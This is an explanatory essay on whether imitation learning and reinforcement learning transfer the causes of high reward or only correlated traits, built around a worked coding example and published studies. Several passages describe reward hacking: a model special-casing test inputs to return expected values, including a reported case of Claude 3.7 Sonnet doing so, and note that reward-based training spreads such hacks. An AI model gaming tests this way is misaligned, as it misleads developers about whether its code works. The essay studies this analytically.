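# Does imitating high-reward outputs pass on the causes of success or only its correlates?

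## The question and the terms it needs

A developer can train a language model on a task by imitation or by reinforcement learning (RL). In imitation, also called distillation, the developer collects outputs from a stronger model, often keeps only the ones that scored well, and trains a weaker model to produce text like them. In RL, the weaker model attempts the task, and the developer scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

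A high-scoring output contains the features that earned its score, along with incidental ones such as phrasing and layout. It may also contain a shortcut that fooled the grader. A model that imitates such outputs might learn the features that produced the success, features that merely accompanied them, or both. Which features it learns affects how well it handles new problems and whether it picks up habits that nobody rewarded.

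The *student* is a model that learns from the outputs or scores of another model, the *teacher*. A *high-reward output* is one that a grader scored well. The grader may be a test suite, a program that checks answers, or a *reward model*, which predicts human ratings. A *trait* is a stable tendency that shows in a model's outputs or decisions.

### A coding model with four tendencies

Suppose a teacher writes Python functions and automatic tests grade them. The reward is 1 if the function passes every test and 0 otherwise. The teacher has four tendencies. First, it writes code that checks edge cases, such as whether a list is empty before averaging it. Second, on some problems it special-cases the tests. For example, a function that should compute averages contains a branch that returns 6 for exactly the list [3, 5, 10], because that list is in the test file. Third, it begins nearly every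 answer with the same stock phrase, whether or not the code is correct. Fourth, it comments heavily, mostly in the solutions where it also checks edge cases.

Special-casing happens in practice. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly, typically after several failed attempts at a general solution. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes a search for chains of `if` statements that check for the exact inputs used in the tests. It suggests changing such an input slightly to see whether the program still works.

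Which of the four tendencies earn the reward? The obvious approach is to compare averages. Write $W=1$ for an output that has the trait, $W=0$ for one that lacks it, and $R$ for the reward:

$$E[R \mid W=1] - E[R \mid W=0]$$

For heavy commenting this difference comes out positive, since the commented solutions are also the ones with edge-case checks. Yet the tests ignore comments. A better approach is to intervene: take an output that has the trait, remove the trait, hold everything else fixed, and score it again. With $Y(1)$ for the output as it stands and $Y(0)$ for the same output without the trait, the quantity of interest is

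$$\tau = E[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0)) \mid W=1].$$

A *causal trait* has a positive $\tau$, so removing it would lower the expected reward. A *correlated trait* appears more often with high reward, or in a high-scoring model, but has $\tau = 0$.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use this quantity to find out what reward models respond to. One of their experiments shows how badly comparing averages can mislead. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had a reward model score all the reviews. Comparing averages made it seem that opening with a vowel lowered the reward, and this apparent effect grew as they added more typos, while their estimate of the causal effect stayed near zero.

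Applied to the coding model, the intervention gives this:

| Tendency | Does removing it lower the pass rate? | Do the developers want it? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks edge cases | Yes | Yes | Causal trait |
| Special-cases the tests | Yes | No | Causal trait, and a reward hack |
| Opens with a stock phrase | No | Indifferent | Correlated trait (teacher habit) |
| Comments heavily | No | Indifferent | Correlated trait (linked trait) |

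A *teacher habit* is a trait that appears in both the teacher's successes and its failures. It goes with high reward only in that a high-scoring model has it. A *linked trait* tends to occur in the same outputs as a trait that causes success. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the measured reward without doing what the grader's designers meant to measure.

A trait can cause reward whether or not anyone wants it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the length of an answer "spurious" because length does not influence the true reward, even where the reward model predicts a higher reward for a longer answer. That usage suits the paper's aim of building better reward models. But a student's training depends on the predicted reward, not the true reward, so if longer answers get higher predictions, length is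 a causal trait by the intervention test. Special-casing is causal in the same way. The "causes of success" that a training method might pass on therefore include reward hacks.

Whether a feature causes reward therefore depends on the grader. If no test supplies an empty list, checking for one earns no reward, even if users would value the check. Special-casing the visible tests stops earning reward if hidden tests replace them. Deciding whether a feature is wanted requires a judgement about purpose, which can be close. The grading instructions in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, treat hard-coded outputs as illegitimate but allow that recognising an input pattern and returning a precomputed answer may be a valid optimisation.

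Removing only one trait is also harder in practice than in theory. When Reber and colleagues had a language model change one attribute of a text, it tended to correct the typos too. They therefore had it rewrite the text twice, changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites, both of which had clean spelling. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also uses approximate rewrites, on the ground that nobody can generate the ideal ones. Removing a tendency from a model raises a further problem, because the tendency may affect the rest of what the model writes. Deleting comments from a finished program never changes its test results, but a model that is not allowed to write comments could conceivably write worse code, if the comments helped it plan the next line. The example assumes that the comments do not help in this way.

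### Five ways to train the student

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an output made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, which are words or pieces of words. The teacher gives each next token a probability $q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The student gives the same token probability $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The grader's score is $r(x,y)$.

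*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the plainest method. The teacher writes an answer to each prompt. Training goes through the answer token by token and nudges the student's weights to make each token more probable. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give the loss in the usual form:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -E_{y \sim q}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

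This formula contains no score, and the tokens of the empty-list check and the stock phrase enter the sum on the same terms. But the size of the update varies. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that it is larger for tokens the student was less likely to write itself.

*Distillation*, in the broad sense, is any training of a student to match a teacher, so SFT on a teacher's text already counts. A richer version uses the teacher's *token probabilities*. At each position the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the written text records only the one it drew. Here the teacher still writes the outputs, but the student has to match the whole list of probabilities at each step:

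$$L_{\text{KD}} = E_{y \sim q}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. It does not use the score either. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that estimating the full divergence from the single token that the teacher drew, then dropping the part that does not depend on the student, gives the SFT loss. Both losses therefore have the same target, but the SFT loss is a noisier estimate.

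*Filtered imitation*, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, brings in the score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the steps: choose prompts, generate several answers to each, score them all, keep the best, and run ordinary SFT on what is left. The answers may come from a teacher or from an earlier copy of the student. With $\mu$ for whichever model wrote them and $c$ for the pass mark,

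$$L_{\text{filter}} = -E_{y \sim \mu}\big[\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) \ge c]\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an answer that meets the threshold and 0 for one that doesn't. The score only determines whether an answer is kept, so a function that passed by special-casing counts as much as one that passed legitimately. The rule for keeping answers also shapes the training set. In Lambert's worked example with five prompts, taking the best answer per prompt keeps one that scored only 0.6, while taking the five best overall drops that prompt and uses two answers from another. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) kept every correct answer to 100 counting problems. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept.

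Training a student model on another model's outputs, which may include text the student would never have written, is called *off-policy*. Training it on its own outputs is called *on-policy*. Thinking Machines argues that in off-policy training the student sees only the situations its teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it then faces situations it hasn't seen in training, and its errors accumulate.

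*On-policy distillation* addresses that. The student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The loss is the average gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$L_{\text{OPD}} = E_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

A token incurs a penalty when the student gives it a high probability and the teacher gives it a low one. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treated as arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong lines of thought were heavily penalised. The wrong final answer was not, because the teacher gave it a high probability given the preceding text. The penalty depends on the teacher's probabilities rather than a grader's score, so a correct program that lacks the teacher's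 stock phrase can still incur a penalty at its opening words. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a variant that samples the teacher's preferred tokens at each point in the student's text and reinforces them whether or not they improve the student's result.

*Reward-based training*, or RL, dispenses with the teacher's text and probabilities. The student writes, the grader scores, and training maximises the expected score directly:

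$$J(\theta) = E_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)], \qquad \nabla J = E_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla \log p_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the output more likely. The baseline $b$ is a reference level, often the average score on that prompt. The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Lambert notes that subtracting $b$ reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. Many recipes add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

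GRPO, the algorithm that Chaudhry compares with filtered imitation, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It weights each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt. Every token in a program gets the same weight, whether it belongs to a useful check or a stock phrase, so only comparison across programs can distinguish the two.

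RL and filtered imitation are closely related. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a model's own correct outputs as an approximation to an RL update. With a pass-or-fail reward and fresh samples from the student, the first step of filtered imitation points, on average, in the same direction as the plain RL gradient. The two methods diverge after that step. In Chaudhry's comparison, filtered imitation drew its answers once, from the untrained model, whereas GRPO drew new ones from the current student at each of 300 steps.

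### What it means for a trait to transfer

"The student learned to check edge cases" can mean at least three things. The student may behave like the teacher on the kind of problem it trained on. It may also do so on new kinds of problem. Or it may produce the behaviour by the same internal computation as the teacher.

The coding model shows why these differ. One student could write an empty-list check because such a line usually follows the first line of a function that takes a list, and another because it works out which inputs would break the code. On list problems, nobody could tell them apart. But if both have to write a function that handles dates, where the awkward input is 29 February, only the second is likely to handle that input correctly.

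Studies that measured these kinds of transfer separately found that one can occur without the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes fidelity (how well the student matches the teacher's predictions) from accuracy on unseen data. It reports students whose predictions differed substantially from the teacher's even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On mathematics, a student's accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with how often its final answers agreed with the teacher's. They also found accurate students whose written reasoning did not follow the teacher's, though they measured this by word overlap, which reflects how a student writes more than how it computes.

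Seeing a model's computation requires examining its internal components. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how GPT-2 (the teacher) and its distilled version (the student), which has about two-thirds as many parameters, continue a number sequence. They disabled internal components one after another and found that the student relied more heavily on fewer of them and had merged some functions. The student had no counterpart to a teacher component that identifies repeated elements. Training only on outputs does not specify how the student should produce them, which is why *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes adding the match between internal components to the training objective.

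### Four views

One view is that imitation transfers the phrasing and layout of good answers but mostly not the ability behind them. A second is that imitation can recover what makes the teacher succeed, because with enough informative examples, the best way to predict what the teacher will write is to use the teacher's actual method. A third is that a student takes on its teacher's traits whether or not anything rewarded them. Work on subliminal learning, in which students pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, supports this view. The view most favourable to RL is that reward-based training selects for what causes reward, including reward hacks, because a trait that doesn't affect the score isn't consistently reinforced.

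## What selecting on reward does to each kind of trait

A small model shows how far each view could be right. In this model, a trait is either present ($z=1$) or absent ($z=0$) in each output. The teacher produces it with probability $p_T$ and the student with probability $p_S = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, where $\ell$ is an adjustable number called the *logit*. Raising the logit raises the student's probability. Each trait has its own logit, and training can change one without changing another. Real networks don't have such separate controls, but the model is enough to show where imitation and reward-based training differ.

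### The push on one trait

Suppose the student imitates the teacher's outputs, and each output counts in proportion to its reward. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, this is filtered imitation. An output that has the trait pushes the student's logit up by $1-p_S$, and an output that lacks it pushes the logit down by $p_S$. Both cases fit the expression $z - p_S$. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, use the same expression for a choice among many tokens. Averaged over the teacher's outputs, the push is

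$$E_T[R(z-p_S)] = E_T[Rz] - p_S\,E_T[R].$$

By the definition of covariance, $E_T[Rz] = \mathrm{Cov}_T(R,z) + E_T[R]\,p_T$. Substituting gives

$$\text{push} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_T(R,z)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{E_T[R]\,(p_T - p_S)}_{\text{copying}}.$$

The selection term is positive when the trait correlates positively with reward among the teacher's outputs. The copying term is positive whenever the trait is more common in the teacher's outputs than in the student's. Reward affects the copying term only through average reward, which is the same whether or not the trait is useful.

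Suppose that in the coding model, programs that check edge cases pass with probability 0.9, and the others pass with probability 0.3. The teacher checks edge cases with probability 0.6 and, independently, opens with its stock phrase with probability 0.7. Its pass rate is then $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. The student checks edge cases with probability 0.2 and opens with the phrase with probability 0.1.

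For checking, the selection term is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times (0.9 - 0.3) = 0.144$ and the copying term is $0.66 \times 0.4 = 0.264$, for a total of 0.408. For the phrase, the selection term is zero and the copying term is $0.66 \times 0.6 = 0.396$. Imitation therefore reinforces the useless phrase almost as strongly as the useful check.

If training continues until the student matches the teacher's passing outputs, the student checks at a rate of $0.54/0.66 = 0.82$ and uses the phrase at a rate of 0.70. Without the filter, the rates would be 0.60 and 0.70. Filtering therefore increases checking but has no effect on the phrase, because the phrase is equally common in programs that pass and programs that fail.

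Copying can also weaken a useful trait. If a student already checks with probability 0.9, the selection term is still 0.144, but the copying term is $0.66 \times (0.6-0.9) = -0.198$, so the total is negative. This student would check less often after training, even though every program it imitated had passed.

### When the student imitates its own successes

If the student writes the outputs itself, $p_T$ equals $p_S$, so the copying term is zero and only the selection term remains, calculated on the student's own outputs. For checking, the selection term is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.096$, less than a quarter of the push from the teacher's outputs, and for the phrase it is zero.

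Suppose the student writes a large batch of programs, fits itself fully to those that passed, and repeats. Its rate of checking goes from 0.20 to 0.43, then 0.69, then 0.87. Each round multiplies the odds of checking by $0.9/0.3 = 3$, because a program with the check is three times as likely to pass. The rate of the phrase stays at 0.10 throughout.

Brun and Sun (2026) prove the general result in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. When the model makes a single choice, the probability of an option after $k$ rounds is proportional to its starting probability times its success rate raised to the power $k$. The process converges to the option with the highest success rate among those the starting model might already choose, because an option with probability zero stays at zero.

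In practice, on-policy training has little effect on a rare trait, even if the student sometimes shows it. A student that checks once in a thousand programs gets an on-policy push of about 0.0006. The teacher's outputs would give it a push of 0.54, about 0.395 from copying and 0.144 from selection. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) makes the corresponding point about whole answers, that no choice of algorithm will make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct ones. So although copying passes on habits, it is also the quick way to pass on a useful trait that the student hardly ever shows.

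Traits with small effects also spread slowly. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) gives the example of a model that starts by choosing equally often between two options, which succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. One round of imitating successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement. It takes about 110 rounds for the model to choose the better option with probability 0.9.

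### Why the selection term does not identify causes

It would be convenient if removing the copying term left only causal traits to move. But the selection term is a covariance, and for a switch it equals

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,z) = p(1-p)\,\big(E[R \mid z=1] - E[R \mid z=0]\big).$$

The bracketed term contains the comparison of averages that was misleading in Reber and colleagues' film-review experiment. Training on reward follows that comparison and never computes the effect of removing the trait.

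Heavy commenting shows the consequence. Suppose the student comments heavily in 30% of the programs where it checks edge cases and in 5% of the others. That makes its overall rate $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. The tests ignore comments, so among programs that check, the commented ones pass no more often than the rest, and the filter leaves the 30% alone. It leaves the 5% alone for the same reason. But the share of programs that check goes up, and commenting goes up with it, from 0.10 to 0.157 after one round and towards 0.30 in the end. If the teacher's commenting follows the same 30% and 5%, the rates work out like this:

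| Trait | Student at the start | Fitted to the teacher's passing outputs | Own passing outputs, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks edge cases | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Stock phrase | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Heavy comments | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

On-policy training keeps out the teacher habit but lets through both the linked trait and reward hacks. If programs that special-case the tests passed 90% of the time and other programs 30%, special-casing would become more common exactly as checking does, from the same starting rates.

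Evolutionary biologists have long used the same arithmetic. The Price equation, which Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives and carries over to machine learning, gives the change in the average value of a trait in a population:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $w$ is relative fitness, or how much each type grows compared with the average, and $\Delta z$ is any change in the trait between parent and offspring. If the population is the teacher's outputs and fitness is reward divided by its mean, the filter raises the frequency of checking by $0.144/0.66 = 0.218$, from 0.60 to 0.82. If the student reproduces the surviving outputs faithfully, $\Delta z$ is zero. The copying term arises because the developer replaces the student's population of outputs with the teacher's before selection begins.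 This replacement accounts for 0.40 of the student's rise in checking from 0.20 to 0.82, and selection accounts for the other 0.22.

The equation is an accounting identity. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, values it more as a general theory of selection than as a way to predict change. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, adds that this kind of regression breakdown only describes change unless further assumptions give it causal meaning. The geneticist R. A. Fisher got closer to causes by using partial regression coefficients, which estimate the effect of one gene with the others held constant. By that measure, commenting has no effect in the coding example, but it still becomes more common because selection acts on the whole covariance between commenting and reward, including the part that comes from commenting's association with checking.

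### Policy gradients and failed outputs

The first step of imitating one's own successes is the same as a reinforcement learning step. Without a baseline, the basic policy gradient (REINFORCE) is $E_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)]$. Reward-weighted imitation samples a fixed batch from a frozen copy of the student and does gradient ascent on $E_{y \sim p_{\text{old}}}[r(y) \log p_\theta(y)]$, whose gradient is $E_{y \sim p_{\text{old}}}[r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)]$. Before the first step, the frozen copy and the student are the same model, so the two gradients are identical. We can check this with the switch. The student's pass rate is $0.3 + 0.6\,p_S$, and the slope of $p_S$ with respect to the logit is $p_S(1-p_S) = 0.16$, so the slope of the pass rate is $0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.096$, which matches the covariance from before.

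Russo proves a version in which the loss averages over only the passing outputs. The gradient is then the policy gradient divided by the pass rate, so the step is larger. A second step on the same batch moves the student further towards the frozen copy's successes, but it is no longer a policy-gradient step. With the coding numbers, repeated steps stop increasing checking once it reaches 0.43, and raising it further requires fresh outputs.

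Dividing by the pass rate matters more when the developer does it separately for each prompt. Davis and Recht show that training then maximizes the logarithm of the pass probability. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 gets ten times the weight it has under the plain policy gradient, while a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 gets 1.1 times. A trait that mainly helps on hard problems therefore spreads faster. GRPO approximately maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the pass probability, which gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the pass probability itself.

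The baseline $b$ that RL recipes subtract from the reward has no effect on the average update from the student's own outputs, where $z - p_S$ averages to zero. On the teacher's outputs $z - p_S$ averages to $p_T - p_S$, and the baseline changes the update itself:

$$\text{push} = \mathrm{Cov}_T(R,z) + (E_T[R] - b)(p_T - p_S).$$

Setting $b$ to the teacher's mean reward cancels the copying term. For pass-or-fail rewards with a pass rate of $p$, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives a weight of $1-p$ for each success and $-p$ for each failure. In the example these are 0.34 and −0.66. The passing programs push the phrase up by $0.66 \times 0.34 \times 0.6 = 0.135$, and the failing ones, which contain it just as often, push it down by the same amount. Checking keeps its selection term of 0.144, and commenting keeps its own, so including failed outputs cancels the push toward teacher habits but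 not the push toward linked traits. Whether this works in practice is a separate question, and it has a problem even in theory.

But the push toward checking stays at 0.144 however often the student already checks. For a single yes-or-no choice this is harmless, since the student just ends up always checking. For whole texts, the update can carry on past the best model. Cao and colleagues study a broad class of updates that learn from another model's outputs, and within it they find two ways to make an update leave the best model unchanged.

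One method weights each output by the student's probability of writing it divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. For a long text, that weight is a product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. The other method adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model and uses the average penalised reward as the baseline. At the optimum, every output has the same penalised reward, so subtracting the average gives zero and the student stops changing.

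Some recipes deliberately keep a little imitation by setting the baseline slightly below the mean. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to adding a term to the ordinary REINFORCE loss that imitates responses from an older version of the model. In the coding example, a baseline of 0.56 would give the phrase a push of 0.06, compared with 0.396 under plain filtered imitation. According to Cao and colleagues, the lower baseline helps by acting as a form of pessimism, keeping the student near outputs for which it has evidence. With it, their guarantee requires data that cover only one good policy, rather than every policy the student might adopt, and the student should then do about as well as that good policy.

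### Luck

Of the programs that skip the edge-case check, 30% still pass. They make up $0.12/0.66$, or 18%, of the teacher's passing programs, so a student that imitates the passing programs learns to skip the check too. In this example, the same program always gets the same score. But an agent that plays against an opponent or depends on an unreliable website faces a random environment, where the same decision can succeed one time and fail the next. Its successes then include bad decisions that worked by luck.

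Two papers from 2022 study this in *return-conditioned learning*, a close relative of filtered imitation. The developer keeps the low-scoring runs and trains a model to predict each action from the situation and the run's final score, or return. At test time, the developer asks for the actions that go with a high score. The Decision Transformer is the best-known system of this kind.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling game with three actions, which the training data contain equally often. One action always pays 1. Another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Of the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A model that imitates those runs therefore earns

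$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, when it could have had 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. The Decision Transformer that Paster and colleagues trained averaged −0.02 even at its best target score, while a method that estimates the value of each action reached 1.0.

They prove that a model can reliably hit a target by imitation only if knowing that a run hit the target reveals nothing about how the environment's random events turned out. The target "earned 1" does not meet this condition, because every gambler in that group won. To fix this, they sort runs into groups that carry no information about those events and condition the model on the average return of a run's group. This method also reached 1.0 on the gambling game, and at Connect Four it scored 0.99 to the Decision Transformer's 0.80.

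Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that the method is near-optimal when the environment is nearly deterministic, the training data contain the requested return often enough, and the requested return is the right one and is updated consistently as rewards come in. The shortfall from the requested return is then at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 2)H^2$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the chance of a random deviation at each step, $\alpha$ is the probability of the requested return in the data, and $H$ is the number of steps.

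One of their counterexamples has only two actions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the good action succeeds 99% of the time and appears in 1% of the runs in the data. The bad action succeeds 1% of the time and appears in the other 99%. Half of all successes therefore come from the bad action, and a model that imitates the successes succeeds half the time. That is up from 2% in the original data, but well short of the 99% it would get by always choosing the good action. A second round of imitation, using the new model's own successes, would raise the good action's share to 99% of runs.

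Return-conditioned learning can also be hard without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a fully deterministic task in which the runs worth imitating become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately can combine the good part of one run with the good part of another, but return-conditioned learning generally can't, because it uses only the score of the whole run. The paper's bounds for imitating the top-scoring fraction of runs are similar, except that this method also discards any useful information in the other runs.

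### When filtered imitation improves a policy

Given all this, one might expect luck to make filtered imitation unsafe in random environments. The author of ml-notes' *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning* set out to show just that and ended up proving the opposite for pass-or-fail rewards. The proof takes a few lines. Let the model choose option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, let the option succeed with probability $q_i$, and let $V = \sum_i \pi_i q_i$ be the overall success rate. A model fitted to the successes chooses option $i$ with probability $\pi_i q_i / V$, so its success rate is

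$$V' = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i q_i^2}{V} = V + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{V}.$$

A variance is never negative, so the success rate cannot fall. With the coding numbers, one round raises the student's pass rate from 0.42 to 0.557. Russo also proves that the result extends to tasks with many steps and random events, provided the reward comes at the end, and that the relative gain from any situation is at least $\mathrm{Var}(q)/V^2$ there. If the model's choices make little difference to success, the method has almost no effect.

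The guarantee is about how the new model compares with the teacher, the model that wrote the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's passing programs passes at a rate of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the teacher. But the student that already checked 90% of the time was passing at 0.84, so the same training lowers its rate to 0.79.

The guarantee also requires success to be what the developer cares about. A threshold on a graded score can break it. ml-notes compares an option that always scores 0.1 with a gamble that scores +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model that picks each half the time averages 0.05. If the filter keeps only scores above 0.1, every surviving run is a gamble that won, so the new model always gambles and averages 0. Keeping every run with a positive score isn't safe either, because it treats tiny and huge scores alike. Russo's solution is to scale scores to between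 0 and 1 and keep each output with a probability equal to its score, which restores the guarantee for the average score. In Russo's simulation with 100 options, a moderately high threshold did better than this rule because it separated the one good option from the rest more sharply. A very high threshold favoured options with highly variable scores and made the model worse.

Mixing tasks can break the guarantee as well. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) study methods that pool runs from several tasks and relabel each run with whatever outcome it reached. Reweighting the pooled actions by their value improves the policies, but pooling averages together policies meant for different tasks. In their two-task example, the final policies earned about 13% less than the initial ones. So a developer who filters outputs should compare only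 outputs meant for the same task and judge them on that task.

### What the switch model leaves out

These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. Russo notes that, apart from one error bound, the paper's analysis does not address finite data or the practicalities of large-scale training. In a small batch, the stock phrase will sometimes appear more often in the passing programs by chance, so the student's use of it will drift a little even though the expected change is zero. In the model, each trait also has the same rate on every prompt, but a real teacher may use the phrase mostly on easy problems. Easy problems produce more passing outputs, so the phrase would then correlate with reward across the whole dataset, and filtering without regard to prompt would select for it.

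The biggest omission is shared computation. In a neural network the same weights affect many traits, so a change that makes checking likelier can alter the stock phrase too. Let $\nabla \ell_j$ be the direction in weight space that raises the logit of trait $j$ fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes that logit by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_j \approx \eta \sum_k (\nabla \ell_j \cdot \nabla \ell_k)\,\text{push}_k.$$

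The products $\nabla \ell_j \cdot \nabla \ell_k$ measure how far two traits depend on the same weights in the same way. The switch model sets the product to 1 for a trait with itself and 0 for two different traits. Suppose instead that the product for checking and the phrase is 0.3. On-policy training then gives the phrase a push of $0.3 \times 0.096 = 0.029$, although the phrase is unrelated to reward and no teacher is involved. If the product were negative, training would suppress the phrase.

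Overlap of this kind can also weaken or strengthen the link between commenting and checking, which exact filtering leaves at 30% and 5%. It complicates copying too, because training towards one of the teacher's traits can change others that never appear in the training outputs. The size of these overlaps in a language model has to be measured, and can't be inferred from the covariance between a trait and the reward.

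## The view that imitation copies the look of success

The switch model gives each trait its own logit, so a student can learn an edge-case check as easily as a stock phrase. Sceptics of imitation doubt that real students work this way. They expect a student to learn whatever is easiest to reproduce, which is mostly wording and layout.

Their argument starts from the SFT loss, which measures how well a student predicts the teacher's text. Some of that text is far easier to predict than the rest. Among 10,000 of the coding teacher's programs, about 7,000 open with the same phrase, which the student can learn as a fixed string. About 6,000 check edge cases, but the right check varies from program to program. A student that can't work out the right check can still learn that a line starting with `if not` often comes near the top. If the check takes up 10 of a program's 200 tokens, a student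 that gets it wrong can still match the other 95% of the text.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about reasoning. It argues that a long chain of reasoning persists in RL only because it helped to reach a correct answer, whereas SFT gives identical updates to filler and to decisive steps. This overstates the contrast, since SFT's updates vary in size and GRPO also weights every token in an answer equally. But plain SFT does lack a comparison between answers that worked and answers that didn't. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" expresses the same suspicion.

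### Students of ChatGPT

The best-known evidence dates from 2023, when developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested those reports in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better.

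On benchmarks, however, the students did no better than their base models on exam questions, factual questions or programming problems, and sometimes did worse. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15, while its style moved most of the way to ChatGPT's. The last column below compares ChatGPT with a second answer of its own, which gives a rough ceiling for similarity.

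| Measure | Base model | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a user asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student model both write an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the student's is completely wrong.

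Whether this counts as missing the causes of success depends on how success is measured. Gudibande and colleagues think crowd workers rated confident, well-structured answers highly because they lacked the expertise and time to check them. If so, confidence and structure did cause higher ratings, and the student models learned both well. These traits did not raise the models' benchmark scores.

The paper also reports a result that qualifies its headline claim. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same base models on them. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17 to 22 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 27, while ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation aimed at one task therefore closed 36% of the gap with ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. On the broad benchmarks,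 a bigger base model helped far more than extra imitation data.

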